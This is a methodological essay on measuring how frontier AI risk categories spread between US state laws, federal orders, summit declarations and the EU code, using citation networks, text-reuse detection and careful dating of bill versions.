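# Measuring how AI risk categories spread between policy documents: citation networks, text-reuse detection and timelines

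## The shared list of catastrophic AI risks and the question of where it came from

Policy diffusion research studies how laws and policies spread from one government or organisation to another. Much of its evidence comes from the citations in documents, the passages they share and their publication dates. Since 2023, governments, legislatures and companies have issued a series of documents about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which has given the field new material to study.

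Many AI policy documents warn of the same few catastrophes. A model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or it could carry out a cyberattack or escape the control of the people running it. Tracing how this list spread requires comparing documents of very different legal force, so it helps to define two terms that apply to all of them. An *instrument* is any document that sets or recommends rules for AI: a statute, a bill, an executive order, a code of practice, a voluntary commitment or an official report. A *risk category* is a named kind of harm, such as cyberattack, that an instrument tells developers or governments to manage.

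### The main instruments

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its opening section lists a wide range of harms, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" focuses on a narrower set (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The definition covers large models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gives three examples: making CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to design or acquire, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

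Two days after Biden's signature, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and refers to "unintended issues of control".

At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

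The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act states the duties of frontier developers only in broad terms, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains, and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is lighter and mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

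New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment to it. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the amended version as final and closer to California's law in some key definitions. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit, on 6 July 2026. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

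### What the instruments list

A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 compares nine frameworks. Six are state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, and the then-pending Michigan HB 4668 and Massachusetts S. 2630. The other three are the EU code's safety and security chapter, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

All six state bills cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. CSIS finds that four of them also cover loss of control: SB 53, the final version of RAISE, SB 315 and the Massachusetts bill. The EU code adds what CSIS calls societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

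CSIS emphasizes the differences between the nine frameworks. It says they agree on what developers must do (write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them) but agree much less on which risks those duties cover. Any explanation therefore has to account for a common core with varying additions rather than a single identical list.

The texts differ more than a chart of categories can show. The table below lists the harms that each instrument links to frontier models. The entry for the EU code follows CSIS.

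| Instrument | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Other harms | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023), definition of covered models | CBRN | Powerful offensive cyber operations | Evading human control or oversight | None | No figure |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Biotechnology only | Cybersecurity | "Issues of control" | Disinformation | No figure |
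| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Not named | Not named | Not named | "Severe risks" in general | Companies set their own thresholds |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | CBRN | Attacks on critical infrastructure | No separate item | Crimes with limited human oversight; comparable grave harms | Mass casualties; for cyberattack and crime, alternatively $500 million in damage |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Large-scale manipulation; threats to fundamental rights | No comparable casualty or dollar figure |
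| California SB 53 (September 2025), New York RAISE as amended (March 2026), Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | CBRN | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Evading the control of developer or user | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |

The Seoul row shows that not every frontier AI document contains the list. The companies promised to manage severe risks without agreeing on what those were. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* summarises a separate ministerial statement from the same summit, in which 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds for risks that include AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. A count of instruments that mention weapons would therefore include the ministerial statement but not the companies'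 commitments.

A category can also keep its name while its contents change. AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered cyberattacks that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a cyberattack only when the model itself acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack by a person following a model's precise instructions would therefore fall under the first bill's item but not the second's, though a chart of risk categories would mark both bills as covering cyberattacks.

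CSIS credits SB 53 with being the first of the nine state bills it tracked to add loss of control. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506), a February 2025 bill outside those nine, also listed a model "evading the control of its developer or user". SB 53 entered the California legislature in January 2025 and became law in September, so which of the two bills included the item first depends on when it was added to California's drafts. The federal order had already included evasion of human control in 2023.

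### Diffusion and convergence

*Convergence* means that instruments become more alike, whatever the cause. Showing it requires comparing texts at two or more points in time. New York is a clear example. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the newly signed act with California's SB 53 and found a threshold of 100 deaths in New York and 50 in California. These figures are the law firm's shorthand, at least for California, whose statute also counts serious injuries. After the March 2026 amendment, the two states had the same figure.

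*Diffusion* means that an earlier instrument caused a later one to read differently than it otherwise would have. New York's amendment is a strong candidate, since it brought the state's text into line with a law that California had enacted months earlier. But similarity alone does not establish diffusion. Two legislatures can adopt the same category because they read the same research on biological weapons, hear from the same companies, or take their wording from a *common source*, meaning a third document or drafter.

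The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration illustrate the problem. Both mention cyber risks, biological risks and human control. The order was published only two days before the declaration, so the diplomats at Bletchley can hardly have built their list from the published version. They may have seen drafts of the order, the order's drafters may have seen drafts of the declaration, or both groups may have relied on the same advisers. The two published texts are consistent with each of these explanations.

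Diffusion can also happen without convergence, when drafters learn from an earlier document what to leave out. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was among its most disputed provisions, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. If SB 1047's fate led later drafters to omit the requirement, its influence appears as a difference between the bills, which a program that scores documents by similarity would miss.

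Commentators explain the overlap in different ways. On the blog Inside Global Tech, lawyers wrote in 2024 that SB 1047 "draws on concepts from" Biden's order, which is a claim of direct borrowing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. CSIS attributes the wider similarity to parallel work by overlapping groups of people. These accounts can all be partly right, because they concern different sets of documents and because the parts of a definition can have different origins.

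### A category, its wording and its threshold

Three parts of a risk definition can spread between documents independently: the category, its wording, and the *threshold*, the number that sets how large a harm must be before the rule applies.

Loss of control appears in both the executive order and SB 53, but in different words. The executive order refers to a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". SB 53 refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A reader will recognise the same fear in both, but a search for identical phrases would find almost nothing, and the resemblance between "evasion" and "evading" is too slight to prove that one drafter worked from the other's text. The state provision is also broader in one respect, since it does not require deception.

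A threshold can change while the wording around it stays mostly the same. An early California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 gives a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and a later Assembly analysis gives more than 50. Both include the alternative test of $1 billion in damage. A researcher who tracked only one of these figures would either miss the change or, if it was the casualty figure, might mistake the two drafts for different proposals.

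Bills can also use different terms for a similar concept. HB 3506 in Illinois used "critical risk", the first signed version of RAISE used "critical harm", and SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk". All three attached a figure of $1 billion to the concept, but this is weak evidence of copying because separate drafters could easily settle on such a round number. The compute threshold in the state laws is more distinctive. They apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a figure that CSIS traces to Executive Order 14110. The figure outlasted the order, which had been out of force for eight months when Newsom signed SB 53.

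The definitions of catastrophic risk in the California, New York and Illinois laws match in every part, including the casualty and dollar figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. This match is much stronger evidence of shared drafting than a common interest in the same dangers would be, but it doesn't establish who drafted the wording first or how it reached each legislature.

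### Citations, shared wording and dates

Documents preserve three kinds of trace that bear on such questions.

A *citation* gives researchers a dated link from one document to another. The legislative findings in SB 53, for instance, name the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. The citation does not show which provisions, if any, came from the report, and drafters can borrow from a document without citing it.

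*Shared wording* means that the same or nearly the same language appears in two documents, whether or not either cites the other. California's findings begin by stating that the state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) opens with the same claim about New York and, like California's findings, goes on to praise the state's "remarkable public and private universities". New York's findings do not mention California. Two legislatures are unlikely to have written that passage independently, so the match is good evidence of a textual connection that a study of citations would have missed. The match alone does not show whether New York copied California, California copied New York, or both worked from someone else's draft.

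*Dates* show which texts could have borrowed from which. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's amending bill is dated 8 January 2026, so the New York bill cannot be the source of California's enacted wording. A timeline needs the date of the relevant wording, because a bill's contents can change after it is filed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a legislative tracking record, shows that Illinois SB 315 was filed on 24 January 2025, eight months before California's law. As introduced, the bill made only technical changes to a lending statute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The amendments that turned it into an AI law date from May 2026. A timeline that used the filing date would wrongly place the Illinois AI provisions before California's.

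## Assembling the documents: selection, versions and dates

A researcher must first choose which policy documents to compare and collect every *version* of each. A version is a document's text at one dated stage, such as a bill as introduced or as amended. The researcher then cleans the files, divides them into comparable passages and dates each version. Errors in this preparation carry through to every later measurement, and a wrong date can reverse the apparent direction of borrowing.

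### Choosing the instruments

Finding the AI bills in American legislatures takes judgement. For a project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, assembled 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They searched for about fifty terms longer than "AI", partly because "ai" is a word in Hawaiian and "AI/AN" is short for "American Indian and Alaska Native". A bill that contained neither "artificial intelligence" nor "automated decision" needed at least four keyword matches, or enough matches for its length. This rule removed an Arizona pornography bill that mentions facial recognition once. The search still missed bills that the team already knew about, such as Utah's SB 131. They added the phrase "Information Technology Act" to catch them, but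 this kind of fix depends on knowing that the missed bill exists.

Four further choices narrowed the set:

- The team dropped about 89 bills with "budget", "fiscal" or "appropriation" in the title, so an AI clause inside a spending bill would escape notice.
- They left out Puerto Rico's bills, which are generally in Spanish and have no official English translation. More than 20 of these concern AI.
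- They kept only the latest version of each bill. A bill that borrowed a clause and later deleted it would show no sign of the borrowing.
- They trimmed the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping the opening and the text around each keyword. On average 23% of the words in those bills survived. A passage on weapons that stood too far from any keyword would drop out, even if it matched another bill word for word.

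These choices are reasonable for a survey of American AI bills, but tracing the origin of a risk list requires early versions and complete texts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records each provision word for word in both the original language and English, but it finalised its quotations only against enacted, adopted or in-force texts. Its data can show the final wording in each jurisdiction, but not which draft first contained it.

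A text-matching program can find only documents in its collection. If the collection contains only bills and a legislator took a sentence from a company's safety framework, the program would find another bill with similar wording or nothing, and the legislator's bill could look like the sentence's original source.

This matters for California's SB 53, whose findings cite the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and describe the safety frameworks that major developers had already adopted voluntarily. A collection of bills contains neither the report nor the frameworks. Pham and colleagues dealt with a similar gap by adding three *model bills*, templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from the software company Workday, and the others from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council. Adding sources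 by hand works well when the researcher already suspects that legislators drew on them.

### What the main collections hold

AGORA covers more kinds of instrument than any collection of bills, including executive orders, standards and some company commitments. It is maintained by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to its *Documentation*, the observatory aims to include all federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, along with executive orders, but gathers state and foreign documents case by case. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which used language models to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents, warns that most are American, in English and only proposed. A count from AGORA could therefore find more American than European bills that name cyberattack simply because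 the collection holds more American bills.

AGORA also leaves out laws that apply to AI without addressing it directly, such as general civil rights law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which builds on the MIT classifications, notes the same exclusion. Another rule matters more for tracing text. Screeners reject documents that mention AI only in findings or other language without legal effect, according to Arnold, Schiff and colleagues in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Annotators also ignore such language when they assign subject tags to the documents that pass.

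That makes sense for counting legal duties, but it removes useful evidence of borrowing. California's and New York's findings share a passage about "remarkable public and private universities", and California's findings also cite the expert report. A researcher can recover both the passage and the citation from AGORA's full text, but not from its tags.

The tags also vary in reliability. Arnold and colleagues had two pairs of annotators tag the same 21 documents. Agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.43 for the least reliable tag. Some tags are very broad too. The tag for harm to physical health covers any death or injury, and the codebook's example is a rule on testing devices that detect gastrointestinal lesions, so the tag could not separate bills about biological weapons from bills about medical equipment.

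For American bills, Open States and LegiScan offer much fuller coverage. Plural's *Tools and API* describes the Open States data as covering all 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and Congress, with bill texts, sponsors, actions and votes. Open States collects the data from legislatures' websites and offers it in bulk, but has not yet written the documentation for its bill files. LegiScan's *National Legislative Datasets* provides weekly snapshots for the states, Washington, D.C., and Congress, but does not list Puerto Rico. LegiScan also archives bill texts and amendments going back to 2010. Neither service is designed to hold the Bletchley Declaration, the EU code or a company's framework.

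Digital Policy Alert tracks policies rather than texts, and has documented more than 16,000 policy changes since 2021 across more than 50 jurisdictions, from draft and consultation to adoption and removal. Its staff work from official sources and review each entry in two steps. The database is useful for dating policies, but counting its entries can mislead because one bill may appear several times. Illinois SB 315, for example, has at least three entries, as a testing requirement, an organisational requirement and a cybersecurity regulation. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) reports that the tracker added eight African countries in February 2025, so a later rise in recorded African policies could partly reflect that expansion.

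None of these four collections is organised around citations between documents, for which researchers can use a database such as Overton.

### Recovering each version

Early versions of California bills are fairly easy to obtain. According to California Legislative Information's *Bill Documents*, the site lists the texts of an amended bill from latest to first. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and amended seven times between 27 February and 5 September. In New York, researchers can request each version of a bill by its amendment letter through the New York State Senate's *Bills and Resolutions API*, an interface for downloading bills automatically.

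Illinois also publishes amendments as separate documents, and some can't be understood on their own. One *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, from the Illinois General Assembly, only deletes a sentence about local regulation of AI disclosures, identified by its page and line number in Amendment No. 2. A search of this amendment would find no risk categories. To reconstruct the bill at that stage, a researcher has to apply the deletion to the earlier text.

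Websites and datasets also change, so a study needs to record each file's download date. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) preserves the page for SB 315 as it stood in January 2025, when the bill concerned lending and did not mention AI. Pham and colleagues stopped collecting in April 2025, and their keyword search would not have found the bill. AGORA records a retrieval date for its texts and issues numbered releases, which let other researchers check a result against the same data. Version 1.30.0 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is dated 16 June 2026, almost three weeks before Governor Pritzker signed SB 315.

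### Cleaning the text

Legislatures publish bills in several file formats, and converting them to plain text introduces errors. In text extracted from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (May 2026), the line numbers appear as long columns of digits, and headers interrupt sentences that run across two pages. The law's compute threshold, 10^26, has lost its superscript formatting and appears as "1026". AGORA's copy of SB 53 has "10^26", so a program would treat the two thresholds as different. Deleting every stray number would remove the line numbers, but might also delete the thresholds a researcher wants to compare.

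Revision marks can cause errors that are harder to notice. California's printed bills strike out deleted words and underline new ones, while the plain-text files mark both with special symbols. If a cleaning program removes the symbols but keeps all the words, the output mixes deleted and new language in a version no legislator proposed. The plain text of Illinois SB 315 as introduced refers to "the the Predatory Loan Prevention Act", probably because the marks around an underlined or struck-out edit were lost.

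Pham and colleagues point out that legislatures sometimes use the same marks for both changes to existing law and changes since a bill's last version. California's SB 354 marked both kinds, whereas its SB 1047 marked only the changes between versions.

### Dividing the text into units

The researcher next chooses whether to compare whole documents, sections or sentences. Comparing whole documents is simplest, but it can hide a shared definition. For example, the Illinois law and California's SB 53 have matching definitions of catastrophic risk, but only the Illinois law requires a yearly audit, which makes the full texts less similar. Comparing sections is more precise, and the study of twenty middle powers used one record per section. Comparing sentences is even more precise, and Pham and colleagues compared sentences of at least ten words.

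Punctuation can make that method fail. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, each item in the definition of catastrophic risk ends with a full stop. The matching items in the Illinois text end with semicolons, so the Illinois list is one sentence. A program that split text at full stops would cut California's definition into three pieces, the last being the nine words "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Unless the program counted the item's label as a word, a ten-word minimum would discard that piece and remove the loss-of-control category from California's side of the comparison.

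The definition is usually the best main unit for tracing risk categories, with each numbered clause as a smaller unit inside it. The definition keeps the threshold and the list together, while comparing clauses can show that two bills share their loss-of-control item even when their weapons items differ. Matches between short clauses are weaker evidence of copying, because drafters are more likely to produce the same few words independently.

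### Dating the wording

The choice of date matters most when a bill changes subject, as Illinois SB 315 did. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025) began as a lending bill from Senator Don Harmon. It got as far as a Senate committee's approval in March 2025, and LegiScan lists no action between 11 April 2025 and 7 May 2026. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment "replacing everything after the enacting clause" with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk first appears in that amendment.

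Comparing SB 315's filing date with the date Newsom signed SB 53, 29 September 2025, makes Illinois appear to have had the definition 248 days before California. Using 11 May 2026 for Illinois instead puts California ahead by 224 days. Using the introduction date for both bills puts California first by only 17 days. That order is right, but the short gap wrongly suggests that the two legislatures worked in parallel, when Illinois had a finished California law to draw on. In a May news report, Schweikert (2026) wrote that legislation in California and New York had served as the model for SB 315, which supports the corrected order.

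The databases make this mistake easy to make. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement was introduced* puts the AI act's name beside the 2025 filing date. It mentions the lending law only in its description, so a program that read just the heading and date would miss it. AGORA's record for SB 53 pairs the proposal date of 7 January 2025 with the text as enacted in September. LegiScan's detailed history of SB 315 has Edly-Allen taking over the bill on 23 January 2025, the day before Harmon filed it, and again on 12 May 2026. The first entry is presumably a mistake.

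SB 316, which Harmon filed on the same day as SB 315, is a similar case. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0316* (2025) made a technical change to the Payday Loan Reform Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* later replaced the bill's whole text with rules for AI companions. A researcher can avoid misdating wording in such bills by searching every version for it and using the date of the first version that contains it.

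Other questions call for other dates, as SB 315 illustrates:

| Date | SB 315 | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Not public | Could someone with private access have seen the wording earlier? |
| Introduction | 24 January 2025 | When did the bill number enter the legislature? |
| Amendment | First AI text filed 11 May 2026; Senate adoption 21 May | When could outsiders first read this wording, and when did it enter the bill? |
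| Passage | Senate 21 May 2026; both houses 29 May | When did legislators approve the text? |
| Signature | 6 July 2026 | When could another state copy it as enacted law? |
| Effect | 1 January 2027 | When must developers comply? |

The date the wording became public usually matters most for tracing borrowing. Drafters elsewhere could read SB 53's amendments as California published them, before Newsom signed the bill. The signature date matters for a claim that Illinois followed California because the bill became law there.

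Documents from outside a legislature may have no reliable early date. The news outlet The Record made Workday's model bill public in March 2024, yet some bills from 2023 already resembled it. Pham and colleagues could not tell whether legislators had received the model bill privately or its drafters had drawn on those earlier bills.

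## Citation networks among policy documents

A *citation network* is a set of documents with arrows from each document to the ones it cites. Citations are useful evidence for tracing how a list of risks spread, because a citation usually shows which of two documents came first and that whoever wrote the later one knew about the earlier one. Similar wording alone shows neither. But policy documents cite very unevenly. An expert report may list hundreds of sources, while a statute may name none of the texts its drafters worked from.

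### From references to arrows

Building a citation network starts with finding the references, which take many forms. In *An Empirical Study on the Distributional Characteristics of Policy Citation Behaviors*, Zheng and Liu (2025) sampled 200 climate policy documents and obtained 181 of them. They searched each by hand for footnotes, endnotes, bibliographies, author-and-date references, source notes under tables and figures, and hyperlinks. At least one appeared in 87% of the documents. The rate was 97.1% for intergovernmental organisations, 92.7% for think tanks and 80.4% for governments.

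Laws and declarations can also contain citations. EU legislation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the act, and many American bills open with findings. Recitals and findings can name another document mid-sentence, with no footnote or link.

Searching by hand is too slow for thousands of documents, so researchers increasingly use language models. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied the sources that the public cites when commenting on possible American AI rules. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a few worked examples of each citation style, then compared its output with 4,813 passages they had marked up themselves. For footnotes and reference lists, 81% of the items the model extracted were correct (precision), and it found 81% of the real items (recall).

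A program that finds 81% of the references between policy documents recovers only about 66% of two-step connections, if it misses references independently of one another. For example, to connect a state bill to a federal order through an expert report, the program has to find both the bill's reference to the report and the report's reference to the order.

Next, the researcher has to work out which document each reference means. For research articles this is fairly easy. Tran and colleagues found a standard identifier in 2,504 citations, then matched another 770 by searching Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and accepting only results with a confidence score of at least 0.90. Policy documents usually have no such identifier, as Overton's *How we disambiguate policy documents* explains. (Overton is a commercial index of policy documents.)

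A program that matches citations between policy documents needs to recognize the different names used for the same document. For example, a later document might refer to the report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 by its title, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by its recommended short citation, "Bommasani and Singer et al., 2025", or only by the group that produced it, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

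After matching the references, the researcher can draw arrows between citing and cited documents, but publications differ on which way the arrows point. *Leveraging Text Mining and Network Analysis*, a 2025 study of Chinese farm policy discussed below, points them from the cited document to the citing one, to follow the presumed direction of diffusion. A reader who overlooks this will mistake the documents that cite most for the most cited ones.

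Citations should always point back in time, but treating a bill as a single document can create a loop, because an expert report can discuss a pending bill and a later version of the bill can cite the report. Treating each version as a separate document removes the loop. SB 53 was introduced in the California legislature in January 2025 and the California Report is dated 17 June, so only later versions of the bill could have cited the published report.

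The last step is to classify each citation by its purpose. Zhang and Guan (2022), in *How policies emerge and interact with each other?*, define three types of citation between Chinese policies. For AI instruments, four purposes cover most cases:

| Purpose | What the citing document does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Relies on another document's legal force or mandate | An agency's rule cites the statute that empowers the agency |
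| Evidence | Supports a claim about facts or good policy | SB 53's findings cite the California Report |
| Definition | Takes over the meaning of a term | Executive Order 14110 takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the United States Code |
| Disagreement | Rejects, replaces or repeals the other document | A presidential order rescinds Executive Order 14110 |

Definition citations are the most useful for tracing a risk category because they point to particular wording, whereas an evidence citation may support a sentence unrelated to the category.

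Classifying a citation requires the passage around it, which can be hard to locate. Overton does not look for the citing passage when a document marks its references with bare numbers, without brackets or parentheses. Its software cannot tell which numbers are references, although people can tell from the meaning. Converting a PDF to plain text can turn superscript footnote numbers into bare numbers.

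### Measuring a document's position

A small invented network can illustrate the common measures. Documents B and C cite A, document D cites both A and B, and document E cites B. No document cites C, D or E.

*In-degree* is the number of arrows that arrive at a document. A has an in-degree of 3 and B has 2.

In-degree counts every citation equally. *PageRank*, a measure first used to rank web pages, gives more weight to a citation from a document that others cite often, and divides each document's weight among all the documents it cites. The score of document i is:

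PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/k(j)

The sum covers every document j that cites i. N is the number of documents in the network, k(j) is the number of documents that j cites, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The result resembles the share of time that a reader would spend on each document by following references at random and occasionally jumping to any document in the collection. A cites nothing, so the reader would get stuck there. The usual remedy is to let the reader jump from A to any of the five with equal probability, which gives these scores:

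| Document | Cites | In-degree | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 3 | 0.444 |
| B | A | 2 | 0.240 |
| C | A | 0 | 0.105 |
| D | A and B | 0 | 0.105 |
| E | B | 0 | 0.105 |

A's lead over B is larger on PageRank than on in-degree because B passes all its weight to A. D splits its weight between A and B.

*The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) linked 757 policy documents to 1,156 physics papers. If a policy document cited n of the papers, each of those papers received a weight of 1/n. Without an adjustment like this, a single expert report with hundreds of references could outweigh every statute in a collection.

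Two other measures compare pairs of documents. *Co-citation* counts the documents that cite both members of a pair. In the example, A and B have a co-citation count of 1, because D cites both. *Bibliographic coupling* counts the sources that both members of a pair cite. B, C and D all cite A, so each pair among them has a coupling strength of 1. D and E also have a coupling strength of 1, because both cite B.

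Co-citation counts and coupling strengths can both be computed from a matrix M that has a 1 in row i and column j if document i cites document j, and a 0 otherwise. MᵀM gives the co-citation counts and MMᵀ gives the coupling strengths, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. A document's coupling with older documents is fixed once it is published, but its co-citation count can grow for years as new documents appear. Coupling therefore suits recent laws better, since few later documents have had time to cite them.

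Coupling can also point to a possible common source when two instruments cite the same report but not each other. It can't confirm that source, because the instruments may cite the report for unrelated points.

In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to whole organisations. For each pair of intergovernmental organisations, they divided the number of research papers that both cite by the size of the smaller organisation's set of cited papers. In climate modelling, the overlap between the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the United Nations was 0.59. They call the result a co-citation network, but by the definitions above it measures coupling, because it links organisations that cite the same papers.

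Asatani and colleagues then drew arrows from organisations that tended to cite a paper earlier to those that tended to cite it later. The United Nations, the World Bank and the World Health Organization usually came first. That order is consistent with smaller organisations following larger ones, but large organisations also publish more and may simply find new research sooner.

### Finding a main path

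Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian proposed *main path analysis* in 1989 as a way to find the most important chain of citations through a network. Batagelj's *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* describes an algorithm, developed in 1991, for one version of the method, the search path count. The algorithm was added to the network program Pajek in 1997.

The search path count of a citation is the number of complete paths that include it. A complete path starts at a document that no other document cites and ends at one that cites no others. The invented network has four complete paths: C–A, D–A, D–B–A and E–B–A. Two of them include the citation from B to A, so its count is 2. Every other citation has a count of 1.

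Large networks have too many paths to list, so programs multiply two smaller counts. A citation from u to v scores W(u) × X(v), where W(u) is the number of paths from the starting documents to u and X(v) is the number of paths from v to the end. Two paths reach B, one from D and one from E, so W(B) = 2. A is the end, which counts as one path, so X(A) = 1. The citation from B to A therefore scores 2 × 1 = 2.

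The *main path* is the complete path whose citation scores add up to the highest total. D–B–A and E–B–A tie at 3, and both include the citation from B to A. The tie depends on how the network's starting points are handled. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, work with networks that have a single starting point. Adding an artificial one here, with a link to each of C, D and E, would break the tie without changing any document. Two of the four paths pass through D and one passes through E, so the new links to them score 2 and 1. That brings D–B–A to 5 and E–B–A to 4.

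Price and Evans tested main path methods on artificial networks and on more than twenty networks built from real data. They found little difference between the main paths and the longest paths (those with the most citations), which are much easier to compute. They consider any single path seriously flawed because it includes only a tiny fraction of the documents and leaves out many that are about as important. They recommend keeping every document on any of the longest paths, which in the example would be A, B, D and E.

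Their remedy still leaves out C, which could be a serious loss when tracing a legal definition. A statute that takes its risk list directly from an expert report, and that no later document cites, would be in the same position as C. It might be the clearest case of borrowing in the network, but main path analysis would omit it because its chain is short.

Researchers have rarely applied the method to policy diffusion, according to *Tracing policy diffusion* (2023). One recent exception is *Leveraging Text Mining and Network Analysis* (2025), which covers 3,207 Chinese policies on agricultural science and technology issued between 1978 and 2023. It identified 3,776 citations by searching the main text of each policy for the quoted titles of others. It reports three main pathways, concerned with innovation capacity, the practical use of research results, and the agricultural innovation system.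 Policies spread mostly from higher levels of government to lower ones.

Citation analysis works well on Chinese policies because they often quote the titles of the policies that guide them. This practice may exaggerate the top-down pattern, because a local government has much more reason to name the central policy it is carrying out than to name the neighbouring city whose text it adapted.

### How Overton finds citations, and what it misses

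Overton, which launched in 2019, saves researchers much of the work of finding citations by detecting them across a large collection of policy documents. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a June 2025 copy of the collection, with about 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources. Governments published 85.7% of the documents, and most of the rest came from intergovernmental organisations and think tanks.

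Overton's software looks for text that resembles a reference and extracts details such as the title, source and year. It then searches Crossref for matching research or its own database for matching policy documents, and scores each result by its similarity to the original text. A result above a set threshold counts as a citation. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones, and Overton prefers to miss a reference than to get it wrong, according to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*

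Because of that preference, the citations shown in an Overton network are fairly trustworthy, but a missing citation is hard to interpret. Murat and colleagues found that only 10.6% of documents had a detected reference to another policy document and 7.7% had one to research, though one document had 1,352 policy references.

These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 87% that Zheng and Liu found by hand, so the difference does not measure Overton's error rate. Zheng and Liu examined formal publications on climate policy, excluded blog posts and working papers, and counted references of any kind.

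Several kinds of citation are likely to escape the software:

- Overton can match a policy reference only to a document in its own database. Its main categories of publisher are governments, intergovernmental organisations and think tanks, so an AI company's safety framework may well be absent.
- A passing mention in a recital or a bill's findings may give no title, date or publisher for the software to match.
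- Overton checks for duplicates by comparing titles and web addresses within each source. If several governments post the same summit declaration, their copies could remain separate and split its citations between them.

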